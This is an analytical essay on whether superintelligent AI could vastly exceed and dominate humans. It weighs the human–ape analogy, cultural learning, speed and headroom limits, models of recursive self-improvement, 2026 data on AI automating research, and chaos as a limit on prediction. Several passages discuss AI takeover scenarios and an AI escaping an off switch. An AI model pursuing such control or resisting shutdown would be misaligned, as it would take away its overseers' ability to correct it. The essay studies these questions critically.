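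Bostrom also uses the diagram to forecast that AI will need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and then a village idiot, and only moments to pass Witten. Davis calls the closeness of Einstein and the village idiot "true and important" but says the forecast does not follow from it, because scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking that everyone shares. One reader tried to check the spacing against OpenAI's language models. If GPT-2 (2019) was about as clever as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) was cleverer than the village idiot, an artificial Einstein should have arrived within a year or so. None did, but this is a weak test because GPT-4's mix of abilities was unlike that of any animal or person. It could supply more facts than any professor but could not do physical tasks that are easy for a chimpanzee,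 such as peeling a banana.

### Elephants and mice

Davis questions the link between brains and power by suggesting that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's, yet elephants don't rule over mice, which thrive almost everywhere.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) agrees that brain size proves little. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he argues that humans would probably have evolved much faster if an early hominid had needed only a brain four times as large. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than we do.

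The elephant therefore shows that a bigger brain does not automatically bring more power. It is a weaker analogy for a superintelligence, which could design weapons and plan campaigns better than people can, while elephants and mice can do neither. Over the history of animals, bigger brains seem to have brought little extra power for a very long time, and then a great deal in a short period. The important questions are what changed and whether anything like it could happen again.

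### Brains or culture

Stout and Hecht (2017) describe two kinds of explanation for why human culture is so much more complex than that of any other species. "Individual cognition" accounts attribute this to the evolution of greater intelligence in individual humans. The rival view is that humans succeeded because they learn so well from one another that knowledge builds up over generations.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of the cultural account. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he discusses European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior while eating a fern called nardoo. The Yandruwandha people ate the same plant safely because they had inherited a way of preparing it that removed the poison. Burke and Wills had brains as good as anyone's but did not know this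 method.

Hanson also thinks culture set humans apart. Barak and Edelman argue that the human ability to pass on knowledge probably matters more than the difference in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee. They think individual intelligence has not limited human progress since language appeared. In their example, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more existing work, not because he was cleverer.

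Experiments with children and apes give this view some support. In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans 59%. In the social tests, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

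In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested something closer to culture by giving a three-stage puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved the last stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children solved it within two and a half hours. The children taught and imitated one another and shared what they won, and those who received more of this help got further.

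These experiments show that young children are far better than apes at learning from others, at an age when they are no better at judging quantities, but they don't show that adult humans and adult apes would be equal without culture. The children were toddlers, who can later learn algebra, while many of the apes were much closer to adulthood. Kanzi never learned anything close to algebra, even though he grew up among people who worked hard to teach him.

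Learning from others also depends on the brain, so Bostrom credits intelligence with the achievements of culture. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) attributes complex social organisation and the accumulation of knowledge to human brains, and calls brain power probably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, and a speaker in his paper objects that the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Brains and culture both seem to have been necessary, and if so, it makes little sense to ask which deserves most of the credit.

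A small improvement in brains could even have caused the cultural leap. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes how in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by Lewis and Laland. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is then

*N* = 1 / (1 − *p*)

A skill that learners copy correctly 90% of the time lasts for 10 attempts on average. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. Slightly better attention or memory could therefore give a species much more time to improve a skill before losing it. One commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

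### What machines would inherit

On the cultural account, an AI that learns from human writing starts with much of what made humans powerful, so machines may be unable to repeat the leap that humans made. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He says that evolution improved the brain's way of learning in small steps, and that each brain started almost from nothing, learned for a lifetime and then died. Progress was bound to speed up sharply once people could build on what the previous generation had learned. Developers don't train AI in this wasteful way, so Pope expects no similar jump. Language models have also had a huge written record to learn from since the start, and that record will grow fairly slowly until AI itself adds a lot to it.

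But machines could also be much better than people at passing on culture. A person needs years to teach a skill and usually passes on only part of it, whereas an operator can make an exact copy of a trained program in minutes, so *p* in the formula above would be practically 1. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who can read one another's minds, and suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the point where sharing knowledge becomes worthwhile.

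He also gives the best reply to this suggestion, which is that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. A simplified version of his example shows how. Let a population's pooled thinking equal the number of its members multiplied by the share of their thinking that others can build on:

| Population | Members | Share passed on | Pooled thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | 100,000,000 | 0% | 0 |
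| A small human tribe | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Humanity | 100,000,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| A few perfect sharers | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

The tribe beats any number of apes, but a thousand machines that share everything are no match for humanity. A million machines would equal humanity, and Karnofsky expects hundreds of millions. The cultural account is therefore a reason to doubt that one brilliant machine could do to us what we did to the apes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large population of machines that pool what they learn could do so.

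Yudkowsky doubts that the benefits of sharing came all at once, since the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. He also doesn't believe that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. People can't add to their brains or rewrite their own mental code, but a machine might be able to do both.

Researchers have a similar dispute about whether humans have already crossed a threshold of general understanding. Barak and Edelman point out that simple computers become "universal" at a certain point, after which each can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. They think humans may have passed through a similar transition, and they see no good reason to assume there is another above it. Yudkowsky replies that this kind of universality is easy to achieve without understanding. Someone who can't understand linear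 algebra could in principle simulate a great mathematician with pencil and endless paper, and would still not understand linear algebra. He concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can now imagine, but this is weak evidence, because nobody can list the technologies that people can't imagine.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans rose suddenly but doubts that this tells us much about AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines his argument that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Evolution could not select for skills just because they would matter to distant descendants. It also acted mainly on individuals, who gain very little by passing on knowledge, even though their group gains a lot. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture may therefore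 have been available for millions of years without spreading.

Engineers, by contrast, try to make each system useful. Christiano expects them to add culture-like abilities as early as they can if those abilities make an AI more useful. An AI at a "chimpanzee" stage would then already do valuable work. Capability would rise more evenly than it did in our ancestors, and many slightly weaker systems would be in use before the first superintelligence appeared.

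Ngo divided this into two claims. He assigned a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and 30% to the claim that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. But Ngo became only slightly more inclined to expect a sudden rise, because he thought the dispute was by then several steps removed from the original question.

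Ngo also considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave each a rough probability of being the most important. He put 40% on culture not being worth much until a species is close to humans in other ways. He put 45% on culture being hard for evolution to select, because it takes at least two participants, such as a speaker and a listener, who must be able to trust each other. This explanation fits Christiano's view, but Ngo had a doubt about it because apes did evolve other kinds of cooperation, which face the same problem of trust. He put the remaining 15% on the skills themselves being too complex to evolve easily. These are one person's guesses, but they show how unsettled the biology is.

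A commenter defended Christiano with the example of a physics student who learns abstract algebra unusually fast. A test of algebra alone would show a sudden leap, although the student's mathematical skill had been growing steadily for years. Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the leap from apes to humans is still evidence about minds. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could build nuclear power stations, although its ancestors had only needed to chip stone axes and outwit their neighbours. Engineers might find a similar change by accident.

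Christiano's argument seems good, but it is about how suddenly a gap would open, not how wide it could become. If machines took thirty years to get as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, the gap would end up just as wide as if they had got there quickly. The slower route would still matter, because people would have many nearly equal machines to help them along the way.

### The least intelligent builders of a civilisation

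Bostrom thinks human intelligence is far from any upper limit. In a sentence that Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* takes from his book, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, and that civilisation began soon after some of them became clever enough to start one, before they had time to become much cleverer.

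Whether civilisation came soon after the human brain depends on the timescale. Yudkowsky puts the age of our species at roughly 100,000 years, and farming is about 12,000 years old, so people with brains much like ours lived without farms or cities for most of that time. A defender of the cultural account would say that they had the brains and lacked only the knowledge. But 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations, less than 2% of the 250,000 that Bostrom counts since our last common ancestor with the chimpanzee, so on that scale civilisation did follow quickly.

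The argument gives a good reason to think that human intelligence is close to the minimum for starting a civilisation. But it isn't evidence of how far away the maximum is, which is a question for physics and computer science, or of how much additional power each step towards it would bring.

Yudkowsky tries to fill part of this gap with an argument from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with fewer cells, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew as their algorithms improved, so both better thinking and larger brains must have been worth the energy they required. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can lead people to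 spend more on lighting.

This is fairly strong evidence that greater intelligence remained beneficial up to the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above it. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, not control over the world, and Yudkowsky remarks that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person of his century, had only one child. He also accepts that the benefits may have levelled off in the recent past. The cultural account fits the same facts, because a larger brain is more useful when there is more to learn from other people.

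### What is left of the analogy

The comparison with apes doesn't let us calculate a machine's power from how many times cleverer it is than a person. We have no unit of intelligence for such a calculation, and brain size can't serve as one, because elephants have larger brains than humans. The comparison also doesn't show that one machine would be enough to dominate humanity. A human alone in a forest with a troop of chimpanzees would not control them, and might well be killed. Apes lost to a species whose members shared what they knew over thousands of generations.

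The analogy does show that minds built from similar parts can differ enormously in what they achieve, and that the more powerful side needn't be physically stronger or hostile. Gorillas are in danger mainly because people wanted their forests for other things. The most plausible version of the analogy for machines therefore compares populations. If a great many AI systems learned faster than people and pooled their knowledge better, they might come to control humanity's future much as humanity controls the gorillas'. The cultural account strengthens this version, since software should be very good at sharing knowledge.

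The comparison with other animals still leaves out how machines would gain that kind of power over people. In his TED talk, Bostrom answers people who would simply switch a dangerous AI off by asking why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch. He says the reason is that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. But chimpanzees never had a switch or any control over the design or food supply of the first humans, whereas people choose which machines to build and provide the electricity and spare parts that keep them running. Bostrom accordingly writes in his book that we have one advantage over gorillas, because we get to make the first move.

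## How far above human ability a machine could go

Even if humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation, machines might be able to go far beyond human ability or only slightly beyond it. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. A machine can't outperform the best humans by more than that, however intelligent it is.

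### Headroom varies by task

A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, so a superintelligence would do no better than the child. Other tasks leave only a little room to improve on human performance. If the best doctors read 97 scans in 100 correctly, a machine can get at most three more right.

Go turned out to leave a lot of room above human ability. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The next year DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, had won 100 games to 0 against the version that beat Lee. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, and the best of them were evidently far from perfect play. Nobody knows how far from perfect AlphaGo Zero was.

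A machine can far surpass people at a task without gaining power from it. Barak and Edelman note that a ten-dollar calculator can do sums that no human can, yet nobody fears that calculators will take over. The tasks that matter here are those people use to gain power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and nobody knows how far a machine could surpass people at them. This is hard to measure because a war, unlike a game of Go, can't be replayed to find out how much better a perfect plan would have done.

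The room for improvement can also vary within a single line of work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from AI research. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double that efficiency. But better algorithms cut the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and may cut it much further.

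### What physics allows

Bostrom's case for large headroom starts with the brain's hardware. In a footnote that Bensinger quotes in his reply to Davis for MIRI, Bostrom says that a speedup of at least a millionfold over human brains is physically possible. He gives three comparisons:

- Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals.
- A nerve impulse gives off more than a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires.
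- Transistors switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire.

These figures show that the brain is far from the physical limits on signals, heat and switching. But a machine wouldn't necessarily think a million times faster, because a transistor does much less each time it switches than a neuron does each time it fires. If transistors switched ten million times as often as neurons fire, but a chip needed 10,000 steps to match what a brain does in one, the machine would think a thousand times faster.

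People who follow AI closely disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. *Max Harms's shortform* defends a passage that gave machines a 10,000-fold speed advantage. One critic had called this an "egregious error" and another "utterly false". Harms thinks power consumption is a more objective way to compare brains with chips. On that measure the machines' advantage is much less obvious, since a brain runs on about 20 watts, and Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems would use energy much more efficiently than people do, if at all. Bostrom could reply that his figure for heat describes what physics permits rather than what engineers can build now.

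Speed is only one of the advantages on Bostrom's list. A machine can have more computing elements than a skull has room for, store more, and last longer. Its software can share memories with other copies, and engineers can edit it or add new modules. They can also duplicate it, which is the advantage closest to being practical. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. They reckon that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a human researcher a day:

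10^13 / 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

The estimate of 20 million copies has a tenfold margin of error in either direction, giving a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that AI companies employ. It assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than present systems do. The copies might also duplicate much of one another's work.

Evolution could not have used most of these advantages even if they would have helped. No animal can copy its brain or plug in a second one, so the absence of such minds from nature is weak evidence that they can't be built. Bensinger adds that if a random shuffling of genes can produce an Einstein in one generation, engineers who plan their designs should be able to go further. *The Problem*, an essay warning about superintelligence, argues that giving an AI ten times as much computing power can be as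 simple as connecting ten times as many chips, which is easier than widening the human birth canal to allow for larger brains. The essay concludes that AI is unlikely to get stuck for long at about the level of the best human scientists. That seems right, because nothing about the chips changes when an AI reaches human level. But the argument doesn't show how much better an AI would be with ten times the chips.

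### An hour and a century

A year has about 8,766 hours. If a machine really did think a million times faster than a person, one hour on the clock would contain

1,000,000 / 8,766 ≈ 114 years

of thought. A day would contain about 2,700 years and three months would contain 250,000, which is longer than our species has existed on Yudkowsky's figure of roughly 100,000 years. If the machine asked a person a question and the answer took a minute, it would have almost two years to think while it waited.

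Davis remarked that speed merely saves time, meaning that a slower system could eventually do everything a faster one does. Bensinger replied that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom. A small community of machine scientists whose only advantage was speed could make tens of thousands of years of progress in a few days.

Davis has a point about problems with no deadline. If a theorem is within a mathematician's reach, a faster mathematician just proves it sooner. But in a contest, being first can decide the outcome. Being able in principle to find every security flaw that an attacker finds doesn't protect a defender who needs a week to repair one, if the attacker exploits it sooner.

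The usefulness of speed also depends on how well the machine thinks, since a machine with a fixed blind spot would still have that blind spot after a million years of thought. Much scientific work involves waiting for physical events as well as thinking, and Bensinger accepts that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it might matter more than how fast the machine thought.

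### One mind or the whole system

Barak and Edelman think people may share the universality of computers. This universality is also a reason to expect less from a single superior mind. Their example is the cellular automaton, a grid of very simple cells. Once such a grid is universal, it is limited only by the number of cells and the time available, however simple each cell is.

If people resemble those cells, the resources of the whole group now matter more than the brilliance of any one member. A machine cleverer than Newton would then be useful in a laboratory, but it would not be as far above humanity as humanity is above the apes.

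Two universal systems could eventually compute the same things, but one may be too slow to be useful. A current AI chip performs around 10^15 simple operations a second. Someone doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 114 billion years, or eight times the age of the universe, to repeat one hour of the chip's work.

If total resources are what matter, machines are also gaining quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity multiplies by about 3.3 each year, while the human population grows by about 1%. Like the cultural account of human success, the universality argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a single genius machine than to a growing population of machines.

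### Problems that stay hard

Computational complexity theory seems to set stricter limits. It is the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a problem with *n* items takes 2^*n* steps. Since 2^20 is about a million, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. If planning and science are full of such problems, even an enormously faster machine would get only slightly better results.

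Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist who writes about AI, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the argument that computational complexity limits AI relies on many doubtful assumptions. The theorems mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases, but a solver can accept an approximate answer, use more hardware, or switch to an easier problem. People face the same limits as machines, so an AI doesn't have to escape those limits to outperform people. A small advantage can also be enough to win a contest.

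The travelling salesman problem shows why worst cases can mislead. The task is to find the shortest route through a set of points, and with only 20 points there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. Trying them all is hopeless for a large problem, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points by using methods that rule out most routes without checking them one by one.

The same example gives less support to people who expect machines to far exceed human ability. If ordinary software already finds delivery routes within 2% of the shortest, a superintelligence can shorten them by at most 2%. Some problems may also have no shortcut. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to break a well-made modern cipher, and perhaps none exists. If so, a superintelligence might have to steal the key, as human spies do.

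### Tenfold the computing, fifteen more points

Measurements of AI systems give another reason to expect steep costs. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Using Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues find that the score rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, roughly as

ECI = *a* + 6.5 ln(training compute)

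where *a* is a constant. Ten times the computing power therefore adds about 15 points, whatever the starting point. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. If algorithms stayed the same, one more gain of that size would take roughly ten times the computing power, two would take a hundred times, and three a thousand times. The relation has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so there is no obvious reason to expect the price to fall.

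This is good evidence that each further point takes a lot of computing power, but it doesn't show how much difference a point makes. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in their model as *e* raised to the power of the ECI. On that scale, the same data imply that doubling the computing power multiplies capability by about 90. The returns can look small or enormous depending on the scale, so we need to look at what the extra ability achieves.

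METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. Chan and colleagues report that in METR's data this length initially doubled about every seven months, and that since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Steady gains in reliability could have effects this large. For example, a system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, it can complete 100 steps with the same chance of success.

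The logarithmic relationship is therefore evidence against forecasts that a machine will become unimaginably clever on the hardware it already has. It is weaker evidence against a machine becoming much more useful or dangerous, because ten times the computing power may be affordable and a gain of 15 points may be enough to make that difference.

### Does self-improvement compound?

High costs would matter less if each machine helped to build the next. The key assumption, which Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", is that within a certain class of systems, any increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

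A simple example shows how much depends on the word "equal". Suppose that researchers improve an AI by 10 points, and that every gain of one point lets the AI improve its successor by a further *k* points. If *k* is below 1, the total gain is

10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + … = 10 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.5 the total is 20 points, and with *k* at 0.9 it is 100. If *k* is 1, as Chalmers's thesis requires, the total grows without limit, and if *k* is above 1, each gain is also larger than the one before.

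Yudkowsky calls this number the return on cognitive reinvestment, and he uses the first nuclear reactor to show why it matters. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team let each neutron produce 1.0006 new ones on average. That was barely above 1, but the reaction doubled every two minutes until they stopped it after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow only because a few of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay between generations can therefore matter as much as *k*, and in AI that delay is the time needed to train a successor and put it to work.

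Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. If *k* is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In his example, a system that puts in *w* units of work gets back log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, it gets back about 6.91, using natural logarithms, and reinvesting that gain raises the return only to 6.915. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up world economic growth, perhaps until the economy doubles every year or every month. If *k* is far above 1 and the delays are short, one system improves itself explosively.

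Yudkowsky thinks the explosion should be taken seriously because people could never use what they gained from farming, science or computers to build better brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind. He points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to us as it took to get to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. He admits that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate *k* as Fermi did.

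The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such forecasts depend on growth assumptions with too little evidence behind them. Good ideas usually get harder to find, so *k* should fall as the easy improvements run out. A single step that nobody can speed up may hold back all the others. Physical resources are finite. Past increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in performance, as the logarithm in Epoch's data illustrates. Research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues supports the first of these objections. They found that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

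These objections show that a more intelligent designer would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. But the chip industry could add researchers only by hiring more people, whereas in AI research, AI systems might do the additional work themselves. An explosion would then depend on whether the number of automated researchers grew faster than the difficulty of the research.

### An equation for fizzling and exploding

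Chan and colleagues express this contest in a formula that economists use for innovation. Their 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research work that goes into improving it. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The number λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and *E* grows in proportion to *A*, the formula becomes

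dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. This is a more detailed version of Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty. If the exponent is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before. If it is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so researchers usually report the ratio *r* = λ/β and ask whether it exceeds 1.

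The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use. β is 1 in the first two rows. The last row uses their averages from past data, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 12 days |

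Using the figures in the last row, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI software would be improving ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If *r* never changed, the formula would give infinite quality after about 19 months. That is impossible, and the researchers say that computational and physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1. The equation can suggest how fast an explosion would start, but not how far above human ability it would go.

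The estimates of *r*, which come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, are also shaky. Their central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values low enough for a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a crude measure of research work. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more hardware. Chan and colleagues mention this problem, but also others that could mean the true value is higher than estimated, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's main training.

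Twelve days is also much less than the three months or more that a large training run can take. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much they could improve it this way. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies how the time between rounds of research could affect an explosion, the same question that arose with delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor.

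### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, the company's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.

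None of these figures measures how much AI is speeding up its own improvement. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. More lines of code don't necessarily mean better models, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed they had worked faster.

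Cunningham and colleagues try to use such evidence to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the return on research effort, the increase in research effort from better AI, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates.

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They put the third at 6.5, the slope in Epoch's data. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

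To estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues spread the Anthropic staff's fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives a compounded gain of about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15% a point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

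Small changes to the inputs could shift this conclusion in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. But they also list an estimate that AI algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore more useful as a guide to what companies should measure than as evidence that an explosion is still some way off.

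Chan and colleagues are more alarmed by much the same evidence. They accept that the gains have not reached the threshold, but say that newer systems are probably approaching it. They extend METR's recent trend and estimate that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people several months. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

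An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems learn quickly where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, and many AI research tasks are of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which systems keep getting better at improving algorithms while their other practical skills improve slowly for lack of suitable data. Bensinger raised this possibility in his questions about runaway programming ability. It would leave a machine far above people in some tasks and level with them or below them in others. But a narrow system could also discover a much better way of learning, which would then improve its other skills.

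Hardware could limit even a successful software explosion. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a world in which capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training compute *T* as

C = min(A, T) × T

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, and the machine stays at 100 until it gets more computing power. The real relation is probably less strict, but if it is anything like this, self-improvement in software could take a machine only part of the way to the millionfold limits that Bostrom described. Going further would require manufacturing new chips.

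## The limits of predicting and steering events and people

Even a machine with all the chips it could use might be unable to tell whether it will rain in London two months from now. Critics of the boldest forecasts about superintelligence argue that nobody, however clever, could predict politics, markets or human behaviour far ahead either. They conclude that a superintelligence couldn't carry out the long, intricate plans that taking over the world seems to require.

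Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that many systems are chaotic, which makes the world less predictable than the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined. In 1814 Laplace described an intellect that knew where everything in the universe was and every force acting on it, and for which the future would be as clear as the past. Heninger and Johnson accept that a sufficiently intelligent agent could excel at any task if the world were that predictable.

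### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in the early 1960s when he repeated a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, although the computer had used 0.506127 the first time. The new run followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather. Nothing in the simulation was random, so typing all six digits would have produced the same weather again.

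Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of such a system with a small error δ. After a time *t*, the error has grown to roughly

δ × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The error reaches Δ at the time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*T* is the prediction horizon, or how far ahead the forecaster can see. Better instruments make δ smaller, but δ sits inside a logarithm, so even a huge improvement extends the horizon only a little. If errors double every two days, λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.347 per day. Measurements a thousand times better then add

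ln(1,000) / 0.347 ≈ 20 days

| Improvement in the measurements | Days added to the forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 60 |

Weather forecasting has followed a similar pattern. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that exponentially more computing power has been working against an exponentially harder problem. Beyond about ten days, they say, simulations are less accurate than assuming the usual weather for the time of year.

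The formula overstates how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, because it sets no limit as long as they keep improving their measurements. The climate physicist Tim Palmer argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that there seems to be a fixed horizon for the weather, however small the initial error, because λ isn't the same at every scale. Small whirls of air change much faster than large storms, so errors about them also grow faster, and then spread to the larger whirls. A forecaster who measures finer details is therefore left with errors that grow more quickly.

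In the standard theory of turbulence, a whirl half as large changes in about 63% of the time. Suppose that measuring details half as large as before adds one day to the forecast. Halving the size again adds only 0.63 days, and the next halving adds 0.40. Even if the forecaster could go on for ever, the total gain would be

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

This argument is based on how turbulence usually behaves and isn't a proof about the real atmosphere. AI weather models don't offer an obvious way around it. Some fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, but that is a fault in the models and doesn't make the atmosphere more predictable.

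Pinball is a simpler example. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five. If a machine measured the position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, the error would still exceed two centimetres after 12 bounces. A better computer could not fix this, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurements.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) adds that, as a matter of mathematical logic, a program can't in general calculate how far ahead it can predict. This limit matters less in practice, because the answer can be estimated. Weather services estimate how far ahead they can forecast by running the same forecast dozens of times from slightly different starting points and seeing when the results drift apart. A superintelligence could presumably do the same.

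### What stays predictable

Chaos rules out some forecasts about a system but allows others. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next summer, but past records can be used to estimate how many wet days the summer will have. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. But they point out that the averages of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into different patterns depending on how they start.

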